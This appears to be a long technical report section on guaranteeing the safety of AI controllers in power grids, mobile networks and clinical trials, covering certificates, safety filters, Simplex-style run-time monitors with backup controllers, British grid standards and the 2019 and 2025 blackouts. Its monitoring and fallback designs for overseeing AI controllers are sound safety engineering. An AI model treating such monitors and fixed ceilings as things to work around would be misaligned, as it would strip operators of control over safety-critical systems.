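
Suppose a depot keeps five reserve batteries and a fault has just knocked one out. Each minute, the controller brings one back with probability 0.8 or loses another with probability 0.2. The episode ends when all five are back or all five are gone. Let B be 1 when no batteries are left, and divide it by four for each battery still in reserve. Losing a battery multiplies B by four and regaining one divides it by four, so the expected next value is 0.2 × 4B + 0.8 × B/4, which equals B. With four batteries left, B is 1/256, so the chance of losing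 all five is at most 0.39%, compared with an exact value of 0.29%. An engineer could calculate the exact value directly for a system this small, but the certificate also works for systems too large for that.

The bound depends on the assumed probabilities. If the real chance of losing a battery is 0.3 instead of 0.2, B rises on average and the certificate is invalid. The true chance of losing all five is then about 2%, five times the certified limit. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore propose to keep testing the certificate against data from the running system, which a run-time monitor can do.

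A depot that stays in service for years needs a weaker condition, because each new fault makes B rise again. If B rises by at most c per step on average, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most the starting value of B plus cT. With all five batteries in reserve, B is 1/1024, and a new fault raises it by 3/1024. If the depot expects ten faults a year, the bound for a year is 31/1024, or about 3%. Over several decades the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer useful, so a guarantee of this kind has to include a time limit.

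Finding a suitable B is the difficult part. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that existing methods scale poorly to large or continuous systems. They instead use the value function, which reinforcement learning already computes to estimate how much future reward a controller can expect from each state. With a suitable reward, the value rises on average as the system approaches its goal, so a constant minus the value falls and can serve as the certificate. The theorem covers continuous systems, but only when the controller meets the specification with probability 1. The experiments used only small grid worlds with finitely many states.

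### Letting AI search for the certificate

A certificate is much easier to check than to find, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. This makes the search a good job for AI. ARIA says in its revised thesis that there may be no practical way to write down a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, but that an AI could be trained to find a certificate that a small, trusted checker could confirm.

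Language models are already good at finding barrier functions for small systems. Taheri and colleagues tested them on 100 systems with one to eight state variables, the numbers that describe a system's condition at any moment. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, found valid barrier functions for 41 systems from a single prompt, and for 90 when it could look up similar solved problems and learn from failed attempts. The checks were sometimes approximate because the framework could replace functions the solvers couldn't handle, such as sines, with simpler formulas.

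*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) doesn't allow such substitutions. A language model proposes a certificate, and the software turns it into a list of exact conditions. After a quick test on sample points, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution) searches for a counterexample to each condition, usually for up to 30 seconds. If the solver can't decide, an AI agent tries to write a proof in Lean, a mathematical language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The agent may not alter the statement it has to prove, and the software rejects any proof with gaps or extra assumptions.

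One of their examples has two state variables, a cosine in its equations and no limits on how large the variables can get. The model proposed a circle of radius 1 around the origin as the barrier. Solvers confirmed three of the four conditions within seconds but timed out on the fourth, that the system always moves inward at the circle. The agent's first two Lean proofs failed, one because it cited a lemma that didn't exist, and the third passed.

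The framework verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems (77%), compared with about 60% for a single proposal without feedback. Solvers alone could not complete the verification for 22 of the 81. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) adds a library of control theory whose stability proofs Lean can recheck automatically whenever the system changes, which matters for controllers that engineers retrain often.

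The certificate can also be a neural network trained alongside the controller. Tools such as α,β-CROWN can then check the Lyapunov or barrier conditions, which must be verified over a whole region of states. VNN-COMP 2026 included 80 problems of this kind for a simulated drone with six state variables. Two tools solved all 80, and no other tool solved more than nine. The network had only 275 parameters. The designers had also replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

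### From small systems to large ones

The number of state variables limits these methods more than the controller's size does. If a verifier divides each variable's range into ten parts, six variables give a million boxes and twelve give a trillion. Branch and bound avoids many of these divisions, but the number of boxes still grows rapidly as variables are added. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that even the strongest tools struggle as dimensions rise, and that its hardest system, with 12 dimensions, failed even a search for counterexamples, a much weaker check than a proof. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) substantially reduced verification times on six systems, but still calls large networks a fundamental challenge.

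A power grid or a mobile network can have many thousands of state variables. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, lists power grids among the systems for which finding a single certificate for the whole system is intractable. The alternative is to certify each part separately and then prove that the guarantees still hold when the parts are connected.

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) verifies networks of monotone systems part by part. In a monotone system, raising the starting level or the input never lowers the level later. Each part has its own barrier function, which may rise when a neighbour disturbs it. If a single condition on the connections holds, the rises and falls balance out across the network, and the sum of the local functions is a barrier function for the whole. *Scalable Synthesis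 and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) also works part by part, and it reuses certificates between parts with the same structure, so a long chain of identical units needs little more checking than a short one. Its method allows a new part to be added to a verified network without redoing the old proof, as long as the check on the new part accounts for its connections.

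These methods help most when a system has many similar parts that affect each other weakly. The survey warns that they usually need precise equations for the network, which engineers often lack. It proposes building certificates from data instead, but then the guarantee also depends on whether the data are representative.

### Correcting each action

Engineers can avoid proving anything about the neural network by placing a filter after it. If the network outputs an action outside the permitted set, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action, an operation called projection. Suppose two batteries share a cable that can carry 4 kW, and the network outputs 3 kW for one and 2 kW for the other. The total is 1 kW too high, so the filter reduces each by 0.5 kW, to 2.5 kW and 1.5 kW. For a single linear limit like this, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives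 an exact formula for the projection, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

Which actions the filter can safely allow usually depends on the current state of the system. To keep the single battery's excess temperature at or below 15 degrees, the filter must keep 0.9e + 0.5p at or below 15. At an excess of 14 degrees, this would allow 4.8 kW, so the 4 kW limit applies instead. At 15 degrees, it allows only 3 kW. The filter therefore relies on a thermometer and on the two figures for heating and cooling. If the thermometer reads one degree low, the true excess can rise to 15.9 degrees, which is safe only because the designer left a margin below 20.

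Every state the system can reach must also have a permitted action. If the battery reached 17 degrees, it would still be at 15.3 after a step with no charging, and the filter would have no permitted action to select. A barrier function can rule this out in advance for all permitted starting states. Without one, the system may reach a state where the filter detects the problem only when no safe action remains.

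Projection can also make a controller perform worse. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) notes that the nearest safe action may be a poor choice in the long run, but the best one is often much harder to compute. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the filter during training, so the network learns to act well with it. When an action consists of many numbers, finding even the nearest safe action can take too long. *FAITH* (2026) trains a second neural network to approximate the projection quickly, but the safety condition then holds only up to that network's errors, so the filter must also be verified.

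### Choosing a method

An exact filter backed by a barrier function looks like the most practical choice for a large or frequently retrained controller, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights and so still holds after retraining. Verifying the network itself makes more sense when the network is small, or when frequent corrections by the filter would reduce performance too much.

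| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | Every input in a region leads to a permitted output, for one decision | Inputs stay in the region, and rounding doesn't change the result | Up to millions of parameters for small regions; exponential in the worst case |
| Lyapunov or barrier function | The system settles, or never enters the unsafe set | The equations and the limits on disturbances are right | Cost rises steeply with the number of state variables |
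| Supermartingale | The chance of reaching an unsafe state is below a stated figure | The probabilities of random events are right too | Poorly for large or continuous systems |
| Compositional certificate | The whole network is safe, given certificates for its parts | The model of each part and its connections is right | Well for many similar, weakly connected parts |
| Exact projection | Every action sent is in the permitted set | The measured state and the set are right, and the set is never empty | Regardless of network size; slower for actions with many components |

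## Run-time monitors, backup controllers and safe fallback states

A filter leaves the AI in charge and adjusts its actions. Engineers can also take control away from the AI whenever the system gets too close to a limit. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced but unverified controller runs the system most of the time, and a monitor switches between it and a simple, verified backup controller.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. A fast, unverified program may rearrange a list but not add, delete or change items. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts it instead, so the final list is always correct even when the fast program fails.

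A monitor for a grid or an aircraft often can't quickly test whether an action is the right one. In Sha's approach, it only has to check whether the backup controller could still handle the resulting state. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight-control software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, so the aircraft should stay within limits those laws can handle.

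### Switching while the backup can still recover

A system can be unsafe before it breaks any safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the backup controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable region is the set of all such states.

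The monitor has to switch to the backup controller if the AI's proposed action could make the system unsafe before the next check, or leave it outside the recoverable region at that check. If the system starts inside the region and the monitor follows this rule, the system stays safe whatever the AI does. The proof depends on the backup, the system's equations and the delays, but not on the neural network, so it still holds after the network is retrained, as does the proof for an exact filter.

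Suppose a base station is asleep and its neighbour carries all the traffic. The sleeping station takes three minutes to wake, and the neighbour's load rises by at most four percentage points a minute. The load can rise by 12 points during the wake-up, so the recoverable region ends at 88%. But the monitor samples the load only once a minute. With a threshold of 88%, it might read 87.9%, do nothing, and read 91.9% a minute later, which would be too late. The threshold for the switch must therefore be at most 84%. In the worst case, the monitor then reads just under 84%, reads just under 88% a minute later and wakes the station, which is ready just before the load reaches 100%.

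In general, the switching point is the limit minus the fastest rate of rise times the sum of the recovery time and the sampling interval. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique that takes the same step, shrinking the recoverable region by the most the state can change between checks.

A faster backup gives the AI more freedom. *Data-driven Energy Efficiency Modelling in Large-scale Networks* (2024) reports that waking a carrier, one of a station's frequency bands, takes about three seconds. With that wake time and a check every second, the switching point in the example would rise from 84% to 99.7%.

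Damare and colleagues tested Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small grid with its own power sources. A neural network regulated the voltage from solar panels, and the backup was a droop controller, a simple rule that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. They derived the switching rule from a barrier function and tested it by replacing the network with a dummy controller that kept pushing the voltage up. On average, the monitor switched to the backup at 0.4921 kV, about three control steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the 0.4944 kV limit.

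The trained network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the backup, and never triggered a switch in 100 runs. These runs lasted only ten seconds each, and the proof relied on equations that left out the dynamics of the power lines. With three power sources connected, the simulator's voltages differed from the equations by up to 0.21%, and the switching rule does not explicitly allow for this difference.

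For larger systems, the recoverable region is the hardest part to work out. If engineers overestimate it, the switch may come too late, and if they underestimate it, the backup takes over too often and the AI's better performance is lost. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces unnecessary takeovers by certifying regions for several backup controllers in advance and combining those that fit the current conditions. On a path-following robot, the monitor's decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period.

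Some published safety layers do not use the recoverable region. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each action of a learned grid controller one step ahead and replaces any that would overload a line. On a small test grid with runs of up to 200 steps, the controller lasted 164 steps on average without the shield and 188 with it. A controller that chose actions at random lasted only 102 with the shield. Some shielded runs still ended early because an action that causes no immediate overload can lead to a state with no good action left.

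The monitor and backup also have to keep running when the AI fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the backup, the proof no longer applies. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the AI cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time.

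### The monitor's two jobs

A monitor has to detect when the world model no longer fits, as well as when a limit is approaching. Suppose a stadium empties and the load on the base station rises by six points a minute instead of the assumed four. The monitor reads just under 84%, then just under 90%, and wakes the sleeping station. Demand passes 100% after about 100 seconds, and the overload lasts until that station is ready 80 seconds later. The jump from 84% to 90% shows that the assumed rate was wrong, but too late to prevent the overload. A monitor that had detected the faster rise when the load was at 60% could have lowered the switching point to 76% in time.

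Disagreement among models is one possible warning sign that a model doesn't fit. In *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026) at the equipment maker Ericsson train several neural networks independently to predict how a mobile network will respond, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data are too thin. The neural networks can still agree and all be wrong, particularly about a situation none of them saw in training.

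Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, propose recording the assumptions behind each decision, such as how much capacity is free and what other controllers are doing. The network would recheck a decision whenever one of its assumptions changed. Their review found no general mechanism of this kind in telecommunications.

Both jobs produce false alarms. A false alarm about load wakes a cell that could have stayed asleep, which wastes a little energy. False alarms have more serious consequences in other systems. F-16 fighters carry an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, and Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn it off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and this ranking proved critical to pilots' acceptance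 of the system.

A false alarm about the world model is usually more disruptive, because it casts doubt on every proof that uses the model. The cautious response is to suspend the AI until an engineer finds the cause, which may take days. If a monitor at each base station tests the model once a minute, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, every station will have about 14 false alarms a day.

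Ville's inequality, the rule about gamblers from the previous section, can solve this problem. The monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the model's predictions at odds that are fair if the model is right. It raises the alarm only if its money reaches £1,000. If the model is right, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitor runs. The drawback is slower detection. Even if every reading doubles the monitor's money, the alarm takes ten readings, and in those ten minutes the load on the base station could rise by 40 points.

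The designer also has to decide when to return control to the AI. If the AI takes over as soon as the system is back inside the region, control may switch back and forth. Damare and colleagues wait until another switch looks unlikely for several steps. After an alarm about the world model, it makes more sense to keep the backup in charge until a person has investigated.

### What each sector can fall back on

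A power grid has no safe off state, because shutting it down causes a blackout. If the AI stops, demand keeps changing, so the backup has to take over within seconds and balance supply and demand until the AI is working again. The backup therefore needs its own safety proof, covering every condition in which it might have to take over.

Even a perfectly verified backup controller can't replace a power station that fails if the AI has emptied the batteries and left no plants running below capacity. The definition of the recoverable region must therefore include minimum levels of stored energy and spare capacity, and the AI must maintain them at all times, even when it could make money by using them up.

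**A mobile network** can fall back to turning every cell on, which gives up only the energy that sleep would have saved. Operators know this state well because networks run this way when energy saving is off. For cell sleep, the safety proof depends mostly on a few quantities that engineers can measure, including how fast load rises and how long cells take to wake. Turning the cells back on doesn't undo changes to antenna angles or transmission power, so those settings need stored defaults too.

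Bouton and colleagues' design resembles Simplex. The learned controller decides every hour which cells may sleep, and simple rules in the base stations can wake them within seconds if load rises. But the learned controller also sets the load at which those rules act, and to let a cell sleep, it sets that threshold close to the maximum. For a guarantee, engineers would have to impose a ceiling that the AI can't change, like the 84% in the example. The simulator left out the rapid wake-ups, so the closed-loop experiments didn't test the backup.

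If the algorithm that assigns treatments in a clinical trial fails, a good fallback is fixed randomisation, in which each new participant has a constant chance of getting each treatment. If a treatment itself may be harmful, the trial has to pause recruitment, because fixed randomisation would keep assigning people to that treatment. Participants already on the treatment may still need care, and some can't safely stop at once.

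Neither fallback can withdraw a dose already given. Suppose ten people a week receive a new dose, and a serious side effect appears four weeks later. By the time doctors see the first case, about 40 more people have had the dose. Checking the data every minute wouldn't help, because the side effect itself takes four weeks to develop.

Sha gives a medical example where the protection has to come earlier. After surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump has to block dangerous doses whatever the patient does. An AI that assigns doses in a trial needs the same kind of limit. Less has to be proved in advance for decisions about recruitment or randomisation, which the team can reverse for future participants.

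### People as the backup

Many plans for AI in control rooms rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong. In a Simplex design, that person is a backup controller with a response time and a failure rate. If the operator needs ten minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and wake the base station, the switching point in the example drops from 84% to 44%. If the operator responds too late to one alarm in a hundred, no proof about the AI can bring the chance of failure per emergency below 1% unless the operator also has a backup.

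An incident involving the F-16 system shows how badly a human backup can fail. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The student did not respond to the cockpit alarm or to the instructor, who was watching from another aircraft and radioed three times for him to recover. The automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

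This is an extreme case, since most operators who miss an alarm are conscious. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a 1995 study in which alert pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The automatic recovery therefore starts only if the pilot has not already acted.

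Those pilots were already flying and knew they were approaching the ground, so the study is weak evidence of how quickly a grid operator could take over from an AI after hours of watching it work. An operator who takes over only when the AI fails would also face the hardest situations with little practice. A guarantee that relies on a person would need response times from realistic drills in the same control room, including unannounced ones.

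The F-16 arrangement is more realistic than a human backup for decisions that must take effect within seconds, such as balancing a grid after a power station fails. Operators can still review tomorrow's generation schedule or a proposed change to a trial, because they have hours or days to reject the AI's advice.

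## Writing down what safe operation of a power grid means

A monitor or backup controller can enforce limits only after somebody has written them down. Great Britain's electricity industry has already done much of this work. Its Security and Quality of Supply Standard (SQSS) lists "secured events", such as a fault on a power line, and the outcomes they must not cause. If a secured event would lead to one of those outcomes, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the transmission grid, has to change how the grid is running before the event happens. Bell (2026) explains in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* that operators around the world use rules of this kind because nobody can work out the effect of every possible disturbance to a large grid. Keith Bell, a power engineer at the University of Strathclyde, wrote the review for the energy regulator, Ofgem.

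### The limits as inequalities

Most of the British limits can be written directly as inequalities. The voltage figures come from the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for anyone who connects to the transmission network.

| Requirement | Inequality | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Power balance | Fast reserve ≥ largest loss that NESO must cover | At all times; the loss can be as large as 1,800 MW |
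| Steady frequency | 49.5 Hz ≤ f ≤ 50.5 Hz | Once the grid has settled |
| Brief frequency changes | 49.2 Hz ≤ f ≤ 50.5 Hz | After the loss of any single power source |
| Voltage on the 400 kV network | 360 kV ≤ V ≤ 420 kV | Normally; up to 440 kV for 15 minutes |
| Line loading | Flow ≤ the line's rating | Before and after any secured event |
| Stability | σ > 0, where swings shrink as e^(−σt) | After any secured event |
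| Customers cut off | Lost supply ≤ 1,500 MW | After a fault on a double-circuit line; 300 MW in bad weather if the extra cost is small |

The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. Together they may carry only 1,000 MW, because if one fails, the other takes the whole flow. Lines heat up slowly, though, so they can carry more for a short time. If each line has a 20-minute rating of 1,200 MW and the operator can cut the flow to 1,000 MW within that time, the pair may carry 1,200 MW. The British standard also covers the loss of both circuits on the same towers.

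Stability is harder to express as a number. After a fault, generators swing against each other, and the electronic controls of wind farms and other equipment can also cause oscillations. A positive σ only means the swings eventually die away, so a useful specification would set a minimum σ above zero.

Cutting customers off is the last defence against a complete collapse. At 48.8 Hz, relays on the local networks start to disconnect customers automatically, in eight stages as the frequency falls. Below 47 Hz, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, and Bell thinks collapse would then probably be inevitable. The government's Panel of Technical Experts gives the separate standard for long-term shortages of generation as an expected three hours a year in which supply falls short of demand, and notes that ministers and NESO have in practice aimed for fewer.

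### How fast the frequency falls

When a power station drops out, the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines makes up the shortfall, and the machines slow down. Engineers call this store inertia and measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), each equal to 1,000 megawatt-seconds. The stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so the machines slow by about 1% for every 2% of the energy they give up. This gives the rate at which the frequency starts to fall:

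rate of fall = (lost power × 50 Hz) ÷ (2 × stored energy)

With 120 GVA·s stored, the loss of 1,800 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.375 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it drops from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz in 3.2 seconds.

Until 2026, NESO kept inertia at 120 GVA·s or more. In May it got permission to lower the minimum to 102, which should save about £96 million a year, according to Ofgem's *FRCR 2025 Authority Decision May 2026* (2026). NESO plans to lower it in stages, which it can pause or reverse. At 102 GVA·s, the same loss makes the frequency fall by 0.44 Hz per second, and it reaches 48.8 Hz in 2.7 seconds. NESO's own calculations start from 49.85 Hz, because the frequency is sometimes a little low when a fault occurs. From there it would fall past 49.2 Hz in about 1.5 seconds.

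Britain increasingly relies on batteries for the fast automatic response this requires. Bell argues that inertia is useful but not essential, since any store of energy will do if it is large enough and acts quickly enough.

### What the rules leave undecided

Parts of the standard are too vague for a verifier to use. The standard allows the frequency to briefly leave the range of 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, but only at intervals that "ought to reasonably be considered as infrequent" and for a "tolerable" time. NESO's Frequency Risk and Control Report should define these words, but Bell finds that it doesn't do so clearly. The standard also seems to contain two definitions of which events must not cause unacceptable frequencies. Bell warns that after a blackout, investigators might be unable to establish what the operator was supposed to have done.

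The acceptable risk is also unsettled. NESO covers the loss of any single power source but doesn't buy enough reserve for every larger combination of failures. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) estimates that the frequency will fall to 49.2 Hz about once in 23 years and to 48.8 Hz about once in 30. At the second rate, there is a 28% chance of at least one automatic disconnection in any ten years. Ofgem asked Bell whether the 1-in-23-year figure was credible, and he replied that he couldn't tell from the way NESO had published its probabilities.

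Reducing the risk costs money and usually adds carbon emissions. To raise inertia, NESO pays a gas plant to run and a wind farm to cut its output. At the prices Bell quotes (£112.50 and £42.50 per megawatt-hour), replacing 250 MW of wind with gas costs £38,750 an hour. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), Ofgem at first withheld approval for the lower minimum because NESO hadn't shown in numbers why the saving justified the remaining risk. Bell broadly supported the reduction but wanted better evidence, which NESO supplied in March 2026.

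Sometimes no available action satisfies every limit. Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the regulator, relays a report in *The Times* about 23 June 2026. According to an internal NESO document, flows exceeded five transmission limits that day, one by 700 MW, and the control room had no way to prevent or correct this. An AI controller required never to exceed a limit would have had no permitted action. The specification therefore has to rank the limits in the order the controller should give them up.

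### Where the models go wrong

The power flow equations relate the voltages at different points in a grid to the power that flows between those points. They are non-convex, so a state halfway between two solutions may not be a solution. Suppose a power station at 400 kV supplies a distant city through a line with a reactance (opposition to alternating current) of 40 ohms, and no equipment supports the voltage at the city. For a demand of 1,600 MW, the equations have two solutions, one with 358 kV at the city and one with 179 kV, and no solution between them. A verifier therefore can't check a few extreme states and assume that every state between them is safe.

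To save time, engineers often use a linear approximation that sets every voltage to its nominal value and ignores reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but largely determines the voltage. If the line is rated at 2,500 MW, a demand of 1,600 MW satisfies the approximation's limits, although the city's voltage would be below the 360 kV limit. A demand of 2,100 MW also satisfies them, although this line can't deliver more than 2,000 MW and the full equations have no solution. The approximation is therefore not a sound overapproximation, and a proof that relied on it would not guarantee the city's supply.

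NESO's frequency model is simpler still, since it treats the whole country as a single point with one frequency. But frequency differs from place to place just after a fault, and protective relays react to the local value. Bell accepts the model as a first assessment, provided NESO makes cautious assumptions about whatever it leaves out. A consultancy rebuilt the model in different software and got the same results, which is good evidence that the code is right but not that the assumptions are.

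The model has also had little testing near the new minimum. Bell reports that NESO compared it with three real disturbances, at inertia levels of 172, 210 and 276 GVA·s. A controller that minimises cost would tend to run the grid close to the minimum of 102 GVA·s, where there is less evidence that the model is accurate.

**Inverters and rooftop solar.** Solar panels, batteries and most new wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose behaviour depends on their software. Bell counts them among the hardest things to simulate. He wants the operator to have up-to-date models of them and a way to manage software updates, since an update can suddenly make a model wrong. NESO also has incomplete information about small generators on local networks, including their total capacity and the conditions that make them disconnect.

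**Combinations of failures.** For a grid with 1,000 components in one starting state, checking the failure of each component on its own takes 1,000 simulations. Checking every pair takes 499,500, and checking every group of three takes about 166 million. Operators leave out most combinations because they seem too unlikely. If two power stations each failed at random once a year, they would fail within a second of each other about once in 16 million years. This assumes the failures are independent, but bad weather can make faults on overhead lines 1,000 or even 10,000 times more frequent.

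**Devices that act together.** University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* describes household devices as a source of flexibility equal to several large power plants. Together, they are also large enough to disturb the grid. If 257,000 car chargers of 7 kW each switched on when a cheap tariff began, demand would jump by 1,800 MW. Bell understands that such jumps already show up in frequency records, though they are still small, and he suggests giving each device a short random delay. If the same increase were spread evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by only 3 MW per second. A safety specification for these devices therefore needs to limit how fast their total demand can change, because the grid could fail even if every charger obeyed its own limits.

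### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, but within about a second the grid had lost 1,131 MW of generation. The Hornsea offshore wind farm accounted for 737 MW of this, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant for 244 MW, and small local generators for about 150 MW.

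The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, NESO's predecessor, gives the inertia at the time as 210 GVA·s. By the formula above, the frequency would have started to fall at 0.135 Hz per second. Some older local generators had relays that disconnected them at 0.125 Hz per second, and the grid lost roughly another 350 MW. Without the first 150 MW of local losses, the rate would have been 0.117 Hz per second, just below the relays' threshold.

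Automatic reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz. About a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford also shut down, and the frequency dropped to 48.8 Hz. Relays then cut off about 1.15 million customers, some of them for 45 minutes. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) found that the relays disconnected 892 MW of demand but reduced the load on the transmission grid by only 350 MW. This was probably because about 550 MW of local generation was lost at the same time.

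Before the lightning strike, the grid met the N-1 rule as the operator applied it. The largest single source was supplying 969 MW, and the operator held reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW. Its simulations showed that the frequency would have stayed above 49.5 Hz after such a loss, as it had less than six weeks earlier when the grid lost 1,000 MW in similar conditions. A proof that the grid could survive any loss up to 1,000 MW would probably have been correct, but it wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

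Any such proof would have assumed that large power stations keep running through an ordinary lightning fault. The Grid Code requires this, and requires their output to recover to at least 90% within half a second. At the Hornsea wind farm, the turbine controllers reacted wrongly to the change in voltage and became unstable. The grid operator had relied heavily on the wind farm's own certification that it met the code. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes earlier without reducing output, so a run-time monitor there might have given a warning.

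The proof would also have had very little room for error. With inertia at 210 GVA·s, a loss of 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall at 0.119 Hz per second, but below 200 GVA·s the rate passes the relays' trigger of 0.125. Overestimating inertia by 5% could therefore have made the proof invalid. Ofgem criticised the operator for using only eight events in 2016 and 2017 to estimate how much customers' equipment contributes to inertia.

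A verifier that applied the written rules strictly enough to count the loss of local generators would have rejected the state of the grid that afternoon, before the lightning struck. Ofgem found that a fault on one double-circuit line near Saltend, in Yorkshire, would have caused the loss of at least 1,600 MW, including the output of local generators that would have disconnected as a result. Faults on double circuits are secured events, but the operator didn't believe the standard required it to cover the loss of local generators. It covered them only when the risk was unusually high or when it judged the cost worthwhile.

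Reserves of 1,600 MW could have covered the initial loss of about 1,500 MW if the companies providing them had delivered in full. The fastest reserves fell 17% short, according to Ofgem. A specification that treats contracted reserve as certain to arrive would not account for such a shortfall.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was a failure of voltage control. In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, a 49-member expert panel attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how voltage was regulated, and sudden drops in generation. Together these made the voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect one after another. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) calls it the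 first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

Such a cascade can sustain itself because generators that absorb reactive power help hold the voltage down. If high voltage makes one disconnect, the voltage rises further and may disconnect the next. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the first generators tripped at 12:32 and that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW. Engineers took 12 hours to restore the Portuguese grid and 16 to restore the Spanish one.

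The power-balance limit would not have detected the problem. Power Peak Digest puts the sudden early losses at more than 2.5 GW, and European rules require the continental grid to hold reserves for a loss of 3 GW. Frequency limits would also have helped little, because the voltage was out of control before the power shortage became severe.

When Dalrymple wrote about the Iberian blackout, his example of a rule to formalise was that voltage must never drop below a given level. The grid would have satisfied that rule while its voltage climbed. An upper limit could guard against such a rise, but only if it acted fast enough. Power Peak Digest reports voltages above 435 kV on Spain's 400 kV network. The British Grid Code would allow 435 kV for 15 minutes, ten times as long as the whole cascade lasted. Bell points out that the code also has no specific limit on brief overvoltages and doesn't state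 clearly how generators must respond to them, though NESO has proposed a change that would cover both.

Even a fast limit on the transmission network might not protect everything connected further down. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes evidence from manufacturers that many solar inverters disconnected because of overvoltage. Small solar systems can be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage is acceptable. The specification therefore needs limits at the points where these systems connect, which is where operators have the fewest measurements.

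Limits on oscillations and on spare reactive power would probably have given an earlier warning. The operator could, for example, require enough equipment to be ready to absorb reactive power to keep the voltage below its ceiling after any secured event. But a proof of this would hold only if power stations did what the operator asked. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reproduces a chart from the panel's earlier report showing that the reactive power provided in central and south-western Spain differed from the amount requested. A model that assumed full compliance could have shown a safety margin that didn't exist. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, denies wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

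A proof based on a single-frequency model like NESO's could not have ruled out this blackout, because the model contains no voltages. Nor could a proof based on the linear approximation, which fixes every voltage at its nominal value. A guarantee against this kind of failure needs the full power flow equations, a model of how voltages change over time, and the actual settings of thousands of inverters.

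Run-time monitoring could have helped even without all of that. Modern Power Systems reports that voltages in Spain became more variable from about 9:00 and that larger changes began shortly after 10:30, two hours before the first generators tripped. A monitor that compared measured voltages with the model's predictions might have warned the operator in time, but the operator would still have needed enough equipment to lower the voltage.

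## What has been proved about learned controllers for power grids

Most proofs about learned grid controllers concern dispatch, the choice of how much each power station generates. The cheapest dispatch that respects every limit is called the optimal power flow. Finding it with the full AC equations can be slow, and operators need new answers as demand and sunshine change. A neural network trained on solved examples predicts an answer almost at once, but its prediction may break a limit that a conventional solver would have respected.

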